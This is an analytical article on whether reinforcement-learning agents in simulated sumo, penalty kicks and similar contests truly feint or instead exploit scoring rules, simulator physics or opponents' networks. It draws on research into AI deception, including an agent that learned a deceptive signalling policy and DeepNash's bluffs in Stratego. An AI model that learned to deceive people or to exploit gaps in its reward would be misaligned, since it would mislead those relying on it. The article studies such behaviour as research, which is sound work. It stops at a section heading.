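# Feints and simulator exploits in simulated sumo and other physical contests between trained agents

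## The contests, the fighters and the tricks reported

Artificial intelligence researchers train agents to compete in simulated physical contests. Two jointed figures wrestle, block a path or take penalty kicks under simulated gravity and friction, and a learning algorithm works out how each should move. The figures cannot stand at the start of training, but after enough practice some behave in ways that spectators describe as trickery. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) reported two such cases from work at OpenAI. A sumo wrestler stepped aside at the edge of the ring, and a penalty taker moved quickly from side to side before the shot.

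Both tricks look like feints. In a feint, an agent signals one action, draws the opponent's response to it, and gains from that response by doing something else. But an agent can also win by exploiting a gap in the rules, an error in the simulated physics or a weakness in one particular opponent's network, and these exploits can be hard to tell from feints on video.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a scoring rule rewards or penalises it, and the algorithm makes the actions that came before high scores more probable. Training changes the agent's policy, a neural network that takes in a list of numbers describing the situation and determines the next action. In these experiments, the network outputs a probability distribution over the forces that the joints will apply, and the agent draws its action from that distribution, so the same situation can produce slightly different movements.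 New behaviour starts from those differences, because the algorithm cannot reward a dodge until the agent has produced one by chance.

In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself or of its training partner, so its opponents improve roughly as fast as it does. The physics engine is the program that moves the bodies. At each small time step, it takes the forces at the joints, adds gravity, works out the forces wherever a body touches the floor or another body, and computes the new positions and speeds. Bansal and colleagues used an engine called MuJoCo.

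### The four contests and their scoring

In Run to Goal, two agents start face to face, each with its goal behind the other, and the first to reach its goal wins. You Shall Not Pass uses the same field but makes one agent a blocker, which has to stop the runner and stay on its feet. In Sumo, each agent tries to knock the other to the ground or push it out of a round ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out in which the kicker has to put a ball through a goal 6 units wide and the defender must stay within 3 units of the goal.

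| Contest | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | One agent reaches its goal first | +1000 to that agent, −1000 to the other |
| | Neither arrives | −1000 to both |
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner reaches the goal | +1000 to the runner, −1000 to the blocker |
| | The runner fails, the blocker is standing at the end | −1000 to the runner, +1000 to the blocker |
| | The runner fails, the blocker is down at the end | −1000 to the runner, 0 to the blocker |
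| Sumo | One agent knocks the other down or pushes it out | +1000 to the winner, −1000 to the loser |
| | Draw | −1000 to both |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker scores | +1000 to the kicker, −1000 to the defender |
| | The defender keeps the ball out | −1000 to the kicker, +1000 to the defender, with 500 more for touching the ball and 500 more for still standing |
| | The defender leaves its area | −1000 to the defender, and the game ends |

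The two bonuses for the defender are there for looks. Bansal and colleagues added them because they made the defending more realistic.

In sumo a draw carries the same penalty as a defeat, so a fighter has good reason to force a result rather than circle safely until time runs out. The words "knock" and "push" don't make clear how the code treats a wrestler that falls without being touched. Bansal and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.995 per time step. Measured from the start of a bout, a win after 100 steps is worth about 606 points (1000 × 0.995¹⁰⁰), and a win after 300 steps about 222. The penalty for a defeat shrinks in the same way, so an attacker does best to win early, and a fighter under attack does better the longer it stays in. This alone can lead one wrestler to charge and the other to step aside, with no deception involved.

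Agents that cannot yet stand almost never win, and a reward for winning alone would have taught them very little. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a temporary exploration reward, which they phased out during training. The reward at time step t was

rₜ = αₜ·sₜ + (1 − αₜ)·eₜ·R

where sₜ is the exploration reward, R is the contest reward from the table, and eₜ equals 1 on the last step of the game and 0 on every other. The weight αₜ fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1000 in Kick and Defend. In sumo, the exploration reward gave a humanoid 5 points a step for keeping its body at standing height and took away 5 when it dropped lower. It also subtracted the fighter's distance from the centre of the ring, and charged for effort and for hard impacts. Early training thus drew both wrestlers towards the middle. No term paid for dodging or for misleading anyone, and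 once the exploration reward had gone, whatever the wrestlers did at the edge could earn them points only through the result of the bout.

### Two bodies and what their policies receive

The ant has four legs and 8 actuated (motor-driven) joints, and the humanoid has 17 such joints. Both bodies are common in the field. For example, the Farama Foundation's widely used collection of test environments includes an ant and a humanoid among its MuJoCo tasks. OpenAI's *Competitive Multi-Agent Environments* (2017), the code released with the paper, has ant and humanoid versions of Run to Goal and Sumo, but only a humanoid version of You Shall Not Pass and of Kick and Defend.

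A running humanoid has no motor that acts on its body as a whole, so it can stop only by pushing against the floor or its opponent, which takes time. Physical contests therefore have a point of commitment, after which a fighter can no longer cancel an action in time, usually because of its momentum. A fighter that draws its opponent past that point can gain an advantage even if the opponent's policy responds correctly a moment later.

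A false signal can work only if it reaches the opponent's policy through its inputs. Each ant receives the angles and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and the relative position and joint angles of its opponent. A humanoid receives the same inputs, plus its body's mass distribution, its velocity and the forces in its motors. In sumo, the policy also receives the orientation of the torso, both fighters' distances from the edge of the ring, and the time remaining. In Kick and Defend, the policy instead receives the ball's position relative to the agent and the two goalposts, and the ball's distance from the goal.

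This list does not include the opponent's velocities, so a policy can detect that the other fighter is moving only by comparing one time step with the next, which requires memory. For sumo and Kick and Defend, Bansal and colleagues used LSTM networks, which carry information from step to step, because networks without memory had performed poorly on these contests in earlier experiments. For the running and blocking contests, they used networks without memory. Both reported tricks therefore involved agents whose policies could, in principle, detect a movement as it happened and respond to where it seemed to be heading.

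### RoboSumo, the companion contest

OpenAI released a second paper on the same day. In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) built RoboSumo, a sumo contest for three simulated bodies, the four-legged Ant, the six-legged Bug and the eight-legged Spider. They wanted to know whether an agent could adjust to a particular opponent from one round to the next. Their method, meta-learning, trains the network so that a few small updates computed from recent bouts improve its play in the next round.

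In the main test, an agent fought 100 rounds of three bouts each against an opponent that grew more skilled every round. Over the last 25 rounds, Ants with the meta-learned updates won 44% of the time against another Ant. Ants that continued ordinary training between rounds won 30%, and Ants that relied on the network's memory alone won about 25%.

The contest rewards agents differently from Bansal's sumo. The winner gains 2000 points and the loser loses 2000, but in a draw each side loses only 1000, so a fighter that is about to lose gains by stalling. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also rewarded their agents for moving towards the opponent and for hitting it, and the agents could keep using those rewards to adjust their policies at test time. A fighter rewarded for approaching its opponent may be easier to lure forward than one rewarded only for winning.

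A RoboSumo agent also perceives less. It receives only 13 numbers about its opponent, which give the position and orientation of the opponent's torso and the forces acting on it. The Ant's other 107 inputs describe its own body. The agent gets no velocities for the opponent and no information about the opponent's legs until they touch it, so an opponent could not mislead it by lifting a leg as if to strike. A feint in RoboSumo would have to use the position or tilt of the whole body.

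Al-Shedivat and colleagues also changed the bodies' masses to make the contest fair. When all three bodies had the same mass, the Bug beat the Spider in about 90% of bouts. Raising the Spider to nearly four times the Bug's mass reduced that to about 52%. Designers choose the simulated body as well as the scoring, and a tactic that works at one mass may fail at another.

The RoboSumo paper's claims are about adaptation, and it reports no feints. RoboSumo is useful for studying feints mainly as a second ring in which to look for them. OpenAI published its code with pre-trained policies, and Wang, Das and Millard (2023) later extended it to three fighters in *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems*.

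### What people said they saw

The Bansal paper's evidence for trickery is a few sentences in a paragraph about behaviour on video. The same paragraph mentions humanoids that knocked opponents over with their heads, a blocker that raised its hand, and a runner that learned to duck under it. In one sumo training run, one wrestler had learned to charge, and near the ring's edge its opponent "tried to fool it" by moving aside.

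Bansal and colleagues did not report whether the charging wrestler went over the edge, how often the exchange happened, or whether the other wrestler had done anything to invite the charge. They did note that training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions often produce somewhat different behaviour. The sidestep comes from a single run, and the paper does not indicate how common it would be in others.

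The kicker, once close to the ball, moved left and right quickly "to fool the defender". The evidence for a feint is slightly stronger here, because the defender had learned to move in response to the kicker's motion, so a false movement could send it the wrong way. But Bansal and colleagues did not report how often that happened, or how often the kicker scored with and without the side-to-side movement. A humanoid that has just run up to a randomly placed ball may also shuffle to line up its foot or keep its balance, and that could look much the same on video.

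Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers compared training methods by win rates over 800 games. They also tested whether a sumo wrestler's balance carried over to a new task by hitting it with simulated gusts of wind. Over 200 trials at the weakest force, it stayed up for 372 time steps on average, against 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. But they reported no counts for either trick, and no control bouts in which the kicker could not make the movement or the defender could not see it. The word "fool" is their interpretation of a video, which is reasonable as a first impression.

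Public accounts of the work used bolder wording than the paper. OpenAI's announcement, *Competitive Self Play*, listed "faking" among the discovered skills, between ducking and kicking, without identifying the movement it meant. Saying that an agent tried to fool an opponent already attributes a purpose to it, and calling "faking" a skill treats that interpretation as if it could be established as readily as kicking. Tom's Hardware's *AI Agents Can Learn New Physical Skills On Their Own* repeated the list and added no evidence. The Morning Paper's *Emergent complexity via multi-agent competition* (2018), a blog summary for computer scientists, described the kicker's side-to-side motion as "dummy movements". Discover magazine called the sumo case a "last-second deke", an ice-hockey term for a feint, though it added that the behaviour was "all math".

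The fullest account is Quartz's *When AI learns to sumo wrestle*, published the day the two papers came out. It says the humanoid lured its opponent to the edge of the ring, deceived it into lunging forward and then dodged, so that the opponent fell from its own momentum. This account includes nearly every element of a feint: a lure, a response to the lure, a commitment that the charging wrestler cannot undo, and a gain. The paper describes only a charge and a step to the side. Quartz gave no measurements for the extra details, which may have come from the researchers, whom it interviewed, or from the video. The details may be right, but a reader who knows only the press version would wrongly think they had settled the central question.

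Igor Mordatch, who led the research, told Quartz that the agents seemed to behave as humans might in a similar wrestling match, and that they were also learning "strategies like deception". His impression deserves some weight because he had seen far more of these bouts than any outsider. But it is an impression of how the movements look, and a movement can resemble a human feint without working the same way.

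Quartz also reported, as most other coverage did not, that the team did not know whether the agent had predicted that the dodge would help it win, or whether the dodge was an accident that became a habit because training rewarded it. The dodge very likely began as an accident, since every skill in these contests started as a chance variation that training rewarded. The trained network may also contain something like a forecast of what the opponent will do, but Bansal and colleagues did not report looking for one.

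Whether a move is a feint depends on how it works against the opponent, not on what, if anything, the agent foresaw. A dodge that began as an accident can still win by drawing a response to a false signal, while one made with perfect foresight may give no false signal. An experimenter can therefore investigate how a move works without settling what the agent foresaw.

OpenAI released trained policies for all four contests in 2017, although its notes do not make clear whether the sidestepping wrestler is among them. Moves like the sidestep would need checking before anyone could call them feints.

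To judge whether the sidestep was a feint, one would first look at what happened before the charge. The charging wrestler had learned to charge, and if it would have run at an opponent that gave no sign of standing its ground, the other agent did not lure it but simply got out of the way. For the kicker, one would have to see whether the defender shifts towards the false side, whether the ball then goes to the other side, and whether the kicker scores less when it cannot make the movement. In both cases one would also have to rule out a win that came from the scoring code, from an oddity in the simulated contact between bodies, or from an opponent whose network fails when it encounters any unfamiliar posture.

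## What must be true for a move to count as a feint

To sort feints from other tricks, an experimenter needs a definition that recorded bouts can confirm or refute. A move counts as a feint if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent makes a movement that normally precedes some action A (the signal).
2. The opponent responds to that movement in a way that suits A (the response).
3. The agent does a different action, B (the switch).
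4. The agent does better because of that response (the gain).

All four conditions describe a pattern over many bouts. If a wrestler stumbles in a single bout, its opponent reacts as if the stumble were an attack, and the wrestler wins, we learn very little about how that wrestler fights.

### The four conditions in human sport

The signal has to mean something to the opponent. In *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition*, boxers used a joystick to respond to films of a fighter who attacked, left openings and feinted. They were supposed to leave the joystick alone when the fighter feinted, but experts responded to 47% of feints, intermediates to 30% and beginners to 23%. Presumably the experts had learned to react to the start of a punch, which a feint copies.

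In most sports, though not for the boxers, experience helps people recognise deception. Güldenpenning, Kunde and Weigelt (2017), in *How to Trick Your Opponent*, reviewed 24 articles and found 16 studies in which experts recognised deceptive actions better than novices did. Even so, 17 of the 21 studies that compared deceptive and honest actions indicated that participants anticipated the deceptive ones less well.

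A trained agent learns how to respond to an opponent's movements during training. A forward lean can fool a wrestler whose past opponents usually charged after leaning. If those opponents leaned at random times, a lean gives the wrestler no information about what comes next, even if it looks like a human feint on video.

A feint must also resemble the real move. *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport* (Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh, 2024) describes an early experiment in which people lifted an empty 4 kg box and tried to make it look as heavy as boxes of 6.5 to 19 kg. Observers saw only points of light at the lifters' joints but were still very good at spotting the fakes. A simulated fighter may be easier to fool because it often receives much less information, as in RoboSumo.

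The opponent's response must fit the action that the move signalled. In a basketball head fake, a player looks one way and passes the other. According to *How does practice modulate fake-production costs in a basketball task*, observers respond to this fake more slowly and make more errors. Errors towards the side where the player looked are better evidence of a feint than slow responses, because confusion alone could also cause a delay.

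A move must give a false signal to count as a feint. Sports scientists distinguish this from withholding information, which can also win bouts. A volleyball player who hides until the last moment whether a smash or a soft shot is coming gives no false signal. Raffan and colleagues call this disguise, and they use "deceit" for false information. They also discuss an earlier scheme in which disguise forces an opponent to guess, while false information makes it choose wrongly. A goalkeeper who has to dive left or right would go the wrong way about half the time against a disguised kick, and more often against a feint.

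*Maximising Grip on Deception and Disguise* describes deception as a movement that conveys a false intention and then changes into the intended action. The opponent therefore has to commit while the attacker can still change course. A humanoid that leans too far into a fake attack can't switch and has to carry it out.

A move counts as a feint only if the player who makes it gains from the opponent's response. A kicker might shuffle and the defender might move the wrong way, but if the shot was too high for any defender to reach, the shuffle didn't help the kicker score. A video would still show a fake followed by a goal.

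### The sidestep at the edge of the ring

The sumo wrestler that stepped aside from a charge could have been doing any of three things. The simplest is evading a charger that would have run at any opponent. Evasion meets some of the conditions for a feint, since the charge suits a target that stays put, the target moves instead, and the target gains if momentum carries the charger out of the ring. But the wrestler did nothing to draw the charge, so there was no signal, and the gain doesn't come from a response to one.

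A wrestler facing a charge may stand still until the charger can no longer stop, then step aside. This is usually disguise, because the wrestler hides the dodge without signaling a different move. It becomes a feint only if standing still works as a signal, for instance if the charger has learned to run faster at a stationary opponent than at a moving one.

In the third version, the wrestler braces as if for a collision. The charger speeds up in response, the wrestler steps aside, and the extra speed carries the charger over the edge. This version meets all four conditions. The brief description by Bansal and colleagues could fit any of the three versions.

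### Whether a feint needs an intention

The four conditions don't depend on what the agent wants, unlike many definitions of deception. This difference matters for agents that may simply repeat whatever training rewarded.

Raffan and colleagues make the best case for requiring intention. They say an athlete deceives only by deliberately altering a movement to impair the opponent's anticipation. A penalty taker who loses balance and sends the goalkeeper the wrong way makes what they call an "honest mistake". Without this requirement, they argue, researchers would have to classify an action by how well opponents anticipate it. Some opponents anticipate better than others, so researchers would have to choose whose performance counts and where to set the cut-off.

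Raffan and colleagues' hardest case is close to that of a trained agent. Opponents found the tennis player Pete Sampras's serve notoriously hard to anticipate, reportedly because his junior coach had called out the direction only late in the service action. Sampras learned the concealment as part of the serve, and as an adult he probably wasn't thinking about hiding anything when he served. The researchers conclude that the serve wasn't disguised, though they admit that the case is conceptually challenging. By the same reasoning, a wrestler whose training rewarded a misleading lean would not be deceiving anyone.

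The other side defines deception by its effects. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. They don't require the AI system to have literal beliefs or goals. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, borrow from the study of animal signals. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver's action can benefit the sender, the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's.

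This side explains well why an honest mistake is not a feint. An accidental stumble happens once, and its effect on the goalkeeper plays no part in causing it. If a kicker stumbles in thousands of bouts, and training has kept the stumble because it makes goalkeepers dive the wrong way, "mistake" no longer describes it well. Chen and colleagues list three observable marks of a strategy: the signal becomes more likely as its payoff rises, it recurs and grows stronger in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it changes the receiver's behaviour and the outcome.

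Chen and colleagues are less consistent about feints. Their entry on feints requires foresight and a deep understanding of the opponent's psychology, neither of which appears in their general definition. DeepNash, an agent that learned the board game Stratego by trial and error, is a counterexample to the stronger requirement. Stratego players can't see the ranks of the opposing pieces. In one position shown in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepNash used a weak Scout to chase a strong piece, as its most powerful piece would have done. The opponent brought up its Spy, which can capture that most powerful piece, and lost the Spy to the Scout.

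Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, keep intention in the definition but define it through behaviour, following earlier work by Ward and others. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose a different policy once that outcome was guaranteed. They illustrate this with a small war game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller either defends or retreats, and a target that can't observe its strength then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the action that suits its type. Retreating suits a weak signaller.

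At equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller therefore earns 2 points by defending, but would be attacked and earn only 1 if it retreated. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would do better to retreat, earning 3 points instead of 2. It defends only because defending affects the target's choice, so it counts as intending that choice. Sahbane and colleagues also define belief by behaviour. The target counts as believing that the signaller is strong because the target acts as it would if it had observed strength, and would have acted differently if it had observed weakness.

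They also trained a simple reinforcement-learning agent on this game, and it learned the deceptive policy when no safeguard was in place. By this definition, an agent that only repeats what was rewarded can still have an intention. To apply this to the penalty taker, one could retrain it against a defender that always goes to the same side. If it stopped shuffling, that would suggest it had shuffled because of the effect on the defender. A finished network doesn't adjust its policy when circumstances change, so the test requires retraining and strictly applies to the network together with its training.

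| Account | Intention to deceive | False belief in the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Raffan and colleagues | Required | Not required, since an attempt is enough |
| Sahbane and colleagues | Required, but defined by behaviour | Required, but defined by behaviour |
| Park and colleagues | Not required | Required |
| Chen and colleagues | Not required | Required, in the sense of a belief out of line with the sender's |
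| The four conditions | Not required | Not required beyond a response that suits A |

The functional definition is better for classifying moves because it relies on things an experimenter can measure. But sport's intention-based definition still points to a real difference between agents. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* contrasts agents that learn to deceive by trial and error with agents that target the other side's inferences. Both kinds can feint, but an agent that models its opponent might drop a feint as soon as the opponent stops falling for it, while one that repeats a rewarded habit may carry on until further training removes it. The habitual agent is therefore easier to beat once an opponent has learned the trick.

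The sports evidence is limited in a related way, because Güldenpenning and colleagues included only studies in which the performer meant to deceive. Their figures show that intended fakes work on people, but not how well people cope with movements that mislead unintentionally.

### Five classes and two questions

Winning tricks in simulated contests fall into five classes. A feint meets the four conditions. Plain skill covers wins through strength, speed, balance or timing, including evasion and disguise. A policy exploit gives the opponent's network inputs that make it act badly, without sending a meaningful false signal. A rule exploit uses a gap in the scoring or in the conditions that end a bout, such as one that lets a fighter collect points without contesting the bout. A physics exploit relies on a difference between the simulator and real mechanics, such as a foot that grips the floor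 better than any real foot could.

Feints and policy exploits are the easiest to confuse, because both work through what the opponent observes about the attacker. The difference is in how the opponent responds. In a feint, the response is sensible but based on misleading information, as when a defender moves left because attackers who lean left usually go left. In a policy exploit, the response makes no sense as a defense. If a wrestler kneels and its opponent's legs start to flail, the flailing wouldn't help against any attack that kneeling could signal. A move can also be both. If a defender throws itself full length to the left at the slightest lean, it has chosen the right direction for that cue but reacted far too strongly. An attacker that profits from this is both feinting and exploiting a flaw in the defender's network.

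Two independent questions help to sort the classes. The first is whether the gain depends on what the opponent sees, and the second is whether it depends on the simulator's errors.

| | No simulator error needed | Simulator error needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain depends on what the opponent sees | Feint or policy exploit | Feint or policy exploit that is also a physics exploit |
| Gain does not depend on it | Plain skill, or a rule exploit | Physics exploit alone |

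A move can be a real feint even if it depends on unrealistic physics. Suppose an attacker runs left, the defender commits to the left, and the attacker then stops dead and goes right. The stop might be possible only because the contact solver, the part of the physics engine that computes the forces between touching bodies, allows too much friction at the feet. With realistic friction, the attacker would keep sliding left and the trick would fail. The original move would still count as a feint because the false signal fooled the defender, but fooling the defender in simulation is not evidence that the move would work on a real robot.

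An experimenter has to read the scoring code to find a rule exploit, because neither question identifies one. A rule exploit can occur together with any of the others.

### A small game with a lean

A learning opponent can stop responding to a signal that is always false. A small game with invented numbers shows how often the signal must be true for a feint to work. The attacker leans left, then either continues left or switches to the right. The defender either commits to the left as soon as it detects the lean, or waits. The table gives the attacker's chance of winning, which the defender tries to minimize.

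| | Defender commits | Defender waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker goes on | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Attacker switches | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The attacker does better by mixing its two options, going on and switching, than by always choosing the same one. If it always goes on, the defender learns to commit and the attacker wins 30% of bouts. If it always switches, the defender learns to wait and the attacker wins 40%.

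Let p be the probability that the attacker goes on. Its chance of winning is then

- 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p if the defender commits
- 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p if the defender waits

The defender picks whichever is lower, so the attacker does best where the two are equal. That gives 0.4 = 0.7p, so p = 4/7, or about 57%.

Let q be the probability that the defender commits. The attacker wins with probability 0.6 − 0.3q by going on and 0.4 + 0.4q by switching. These are equal when q = 2/7, or about 29%, and the attacker's winning chance is then about 0.51 with either move. In equilibrium, the defender commits 2/7 of the time, and neither side can improve its chances by changing its own mix.

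The attacker thus follows through on its lean a little more than half the time. If it follows through only 40% of the time, the defender does best to wait every time, and the attacker's chance of winning drops to 48%. A frozen defender, whose policy no longer learns, can't adjust in this way. If it always commits, the attacker should switch after every lean, and would win 80% of bouts.

The necessary share of honest leans depends on how much a wrong commitment hurts the defender. If the attacker's chance of success when it switches against a committed defender drops from 0.8 to 0.5, then at equilibrium the attacker follows through on its lean only 25% of the time, and the defender commits half the time because being fooled does less harm. So "normally precedes" in the signal condition need not mean "most of the time". A feint survives against a learning opponent only if the announced action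 follows often enough that preparing for it is worth the risk.

Measuring the feint's effect in this game requires separating the attacker's switches by what the defender did. At the original equilibrium, switching wins 80% of the time against a commitment and 40% against a wait. Overall, the attacker wins about 51% of the time whether it switches or goes on, so comparing only those two rates would wrongly suggest that the fake adds nothing.

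A real attack also gains more when the opponent suspects a fake. In another Stratego position, DeepNash advanced its most powerful piece while that piece's rank was still hidden. The opponent took the advance for a bluff, attacked with a weaker piece and lost the weaker piece.

*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006), an economic analysis, reaches a similar conclusion with a richer model. An attacker divides its resources between two targets, one of which it prefers, and the defender receives an imperfect signal of which target is getting more. If the defender ignored the signal, the attacker would stop wasting resources on misdirection. The signal would then be accurate, and the defender would be wrong to ignore it. At equilibrium the signal therefore stays informative, and the defender puts more resources into the target it indicates.

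The size of the feints depends on how revealing the signal is. Let x be the share of resources that goes to one target, and p(x) the probability that the signal points there. If p(x) is closer to one half than x is, the signal is noisy, and the attacker makes small feints while putting most of its resources into the real attack. If p(x) is further from one half than x is, the signal is revealing, and small feints no longer hide anything. Predictable large feints also fail, because the defender assumes the opposite of what the signal shows. The attacker then does best to randomise, sometimes putting everything into the real attack and sometimes putting more than half its resources into misdirection.

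Fighters that can follow their opponent's whole body may be closer to the revealing case. If the analogy holds, they should favor occasional large feints over constant small ones. But Hendricks and McAfee assume that players draw correct statistical inferences from the signal, and a trained network may not.

### A formal model of feints for learning agents

Liu and Peng (2024), in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, make the most direct attempt to formalise feints for reinforcement learning. They work mainly with simulated boxing, and their method gives the agents feints instead of leaving them to discover feints during training.

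Liu and Peng start from an ordinary punch, which they divide into three parts. The arm stretches out, makes contact and earns the reward, and then retracts. Because the retraction looks roughly like the stretch in reverse, they build a feint by joining pieces of the punch into a movement that goes out and comes back, like a palindrome. The feint resembles a real attack because it is made from parts of one and stops before the attack is finished.

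A feint on its own scores nothing, so the method pairs it with a follow-up attack. It selects the follow-up first, then searches for a feint that ends in a posture from which the follow-up can start. If a boxer's next punch starts with the right foot forward, for example, the feint can't end with the left foot forward. During learning, the method gives rewards a small weight in the feint and a large weight in the follow-up.

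Liu and Peng argue that the usual ways of valuing future rewards work poorly for feints, because a fixed discount shrinks distant rewards too fast and a plain average weights near and distant rewards equally. The discount seems to be a minor problem for a short feint in Bansal's contests, where a reward that arrives 20 steps later keeps about 90% of its value.

They tested the method with two and with six boxers, using four standard learning algorithms, and report higher rewards in every combination. They also applied it to AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, to measure variety of play. They report a 1.98-fold increase in the share of possible strategies the agents used, with less than 5% extra computing time per game.

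The model meets the signal and switch conditions by design, because each feint copies part of a real punch and leads into a different attack. Liu and Peng describe a successful feint as one that makes the opponent defend in the wrong direction, which is the response condition. But they judge effectiveness by whether the follow-up earns a reward, and rewards could also rise because the added movements give a boxer more options or because the new weights change what it learns to value. To attribute higher rewards to the feint itself, one would need to know how often opponents defended against the unfinished punch, and whether the follow-up landed more often when they did.

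## How self-play training produces misleading moves

Liu and Peng gave their boxers ready-made feints, but the sumo wrestlers and penalty takers in the 2017 experiments started with none, and the scoring gave them no points for misleading an opponent. If any of their moves was a feint, it must have developed from chance movements and the results of bouts. The mechanism proposed below for sumo fits the way the training algorithm works, but Bansal and colleagues did not trace its steps through a training run.

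### From a stumble to a feint

Early in training, a wrestler that hesitates is often losing its balance. An opponent that charges at that moment will usually knock it down, so training makes opponents more likely to charge in response to hesitation.

To a learner, an opponent's fixed habit, such as charging, is part of the environment, just as gravity is. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an opponent's policy stays fixed, one can average over its possible actions and include them in the rules by which the simulated world changes. The two-player game then becomes an ordinary one-player problem. A wrestler can learn to exploit the charge just as it learned to use the friction under its feet, without any concept of deception.

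Because the policy draws each action at random from a bell-shaped distribution, a wrestler near the edge will occasionally hesitate while well balanced, then happen to step aside after the opponent has charged. The opponent's momentum carries it out of the ring, and the wrestler wins.

The 1000 points for the win arrive on the last step, so the algorithm has to pass credit back to the hesitation. A second network, trained alongside the policy, predicts the score from each situation. The algorithm credits each action with the improvements over this prediction that follow it. An improvement n steps later has weight (γλ)ⁿ, where γ = 0.995 is the discount and λ = 0.95 further reduces the weight of later improvements. An improvement 20 steps after the hesitation counts at about 32%, and one 50 steps after it at about 6%. Because the result comes only at the end, Bansal and colleagues computed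 this credit over complete bouts rather than the short stretches used in earlier work.

At first, the second network's prediction jumps when the opponent falls out of the ring. After enough of these bouts, the network predicts a win as soon as the opponent commits to the charge. That moment is much closer in time to the hesitation, so the hesitation gets more of the credit for the win.

A single lucky bout changes a wrestler's policy very little. Each round of training used 409,600 time steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a bout lasts 200 steps, so a round contains about 2,000 bouts, and that a wrestler hesitates and steps aside in 2% of them. If it wins 60% of those bouts and 50% of the rest, it wins 24 of the 40 instead of the usual 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over ten rounds it wins 240 of 400 instead of 200, which chance would almost never produce. The algorithm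 also limits how much the policy changes in each round. Once an action has become 20% more likely than it was at the start of the round, making it even more likely brings no further benefit.

As the sidestep spreads, opponents that charge at a hesitant wrestler near the edge start to lose bouts, and training makes them slow down there or wait. The hesitation then works only if it is sometimes genuine, as in the small game with a lean. The wrestlers also trained against earlier versions of their opponents, which can delay this adjustment. The sidestep could keep winning against versions that still charged after the current one had stopped.

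### What direct evidence there is

The direct evidence is the two descriptions already discussed, of the sidestep at the edge and the kicker's quick movements near the ball. Neither includes a measurement or the order in which the behaviours appeared. If the proposed mechanism is right, copies of both fighters saved during training should first show charges at hesitant opponents, then well-balanced wrestlers starting to hesitate near the edge, and finally rarer or slower charges there.

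Training could also have produced the sidestep without any false signal. The algorithm strengthens whatever tends to come before a win, and a hesitation might help a wrestler only because it gives the wrestler time to plant its feet. It can be hard to tell whether a move works by misleading the opponent. Rho and colleagues trained simulated humanoid boxers that learned to lean back, which let them avoid or absorb punches, and then swing forward into a strong punch. An opponent might mistake the lean for a retreat and walk into the punch, but the lean also stores momentum, which alone could explain why training kept it. Rho and colleagues describe the movement but don't claim that it misled opponents.

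Better evidence supports the more general idea that competition can produce tactics nobody rewarded. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two drones to race through gates. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and violent turns. The scoring included no reward for blocking, but in one race between real drones, the leader entered a gate on a wide path and forced its rival into the frame.

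Pasumarti and colleagues also found that a drone in simulation reached 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent, but only 8.7 once the opponent had crashed. This difference shows that the drone's behaviour depends on its opponent, although blocking obstructs a rival openly and is not a feint. A similar comparison would have helped greatly in the sumo case.

### Fading out the early reward

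A wrestler benefits from learning tricks only if winning affects its score. The fading described earlier ensured this by shifting the reward from standing and moving to the result of the bout. In sumo this took about 205 million time steps, typically 10–15% of training, and after that the agents earned points only from results.

To test the effect of fading, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents with the full exploration reward and the full contest reward throughout. They then matched these agents against ones trained with fading, in 800 games at each of several points in training. The agents trained with fading won clearly in both sumo and Kick and Defend. Without fading, the sumo wrestlers only learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. The defender learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which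 made it easy to stop.

The size of the standing bonus probably explains much of the sumo result. A humanoid earned 5 points for every step it stayed up. If two wrestlers who leave each other alone draw after 500 steps, standing still is worth about 837 points to each, with the usual discount and ignoring the smaller penalties for effort and position. Counting the bonus up to that point, winning after 100 steps is worth 1000 points and losing after 100 steps is worth about −212. A wrestler should then attack only if it expects to win at least 87% of the time. Without the bonus, the threshold is 43%. A permanent bonus thus makes charging a poor choice for most wrestlers, which leaves their opponents no charges to sidestep.

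The exploration reward may still have influenced later behaviour. It drew both wrestlers to the centre, so if they started on opposite sides of the ring, they would have run towards each other. The charge could have begun this way and then persisted under the contest reward because it won bouts.

Later work supports using an early reward that fades, though the benefit varies. Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *KlaskTron*, trained agents for a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic strikers and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. Agents played passively when they were rewarded only for goals. The best fading reward raised their Elo rating from about 1240 to about 1283, a modest gain equivalent to scoring about 56% against agents trained without it. For the drones, adding a permanent reward for overtaking to the reward for progress towards the next gate often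 led to more defeats than the progress reward alone.

### Why memory may matter

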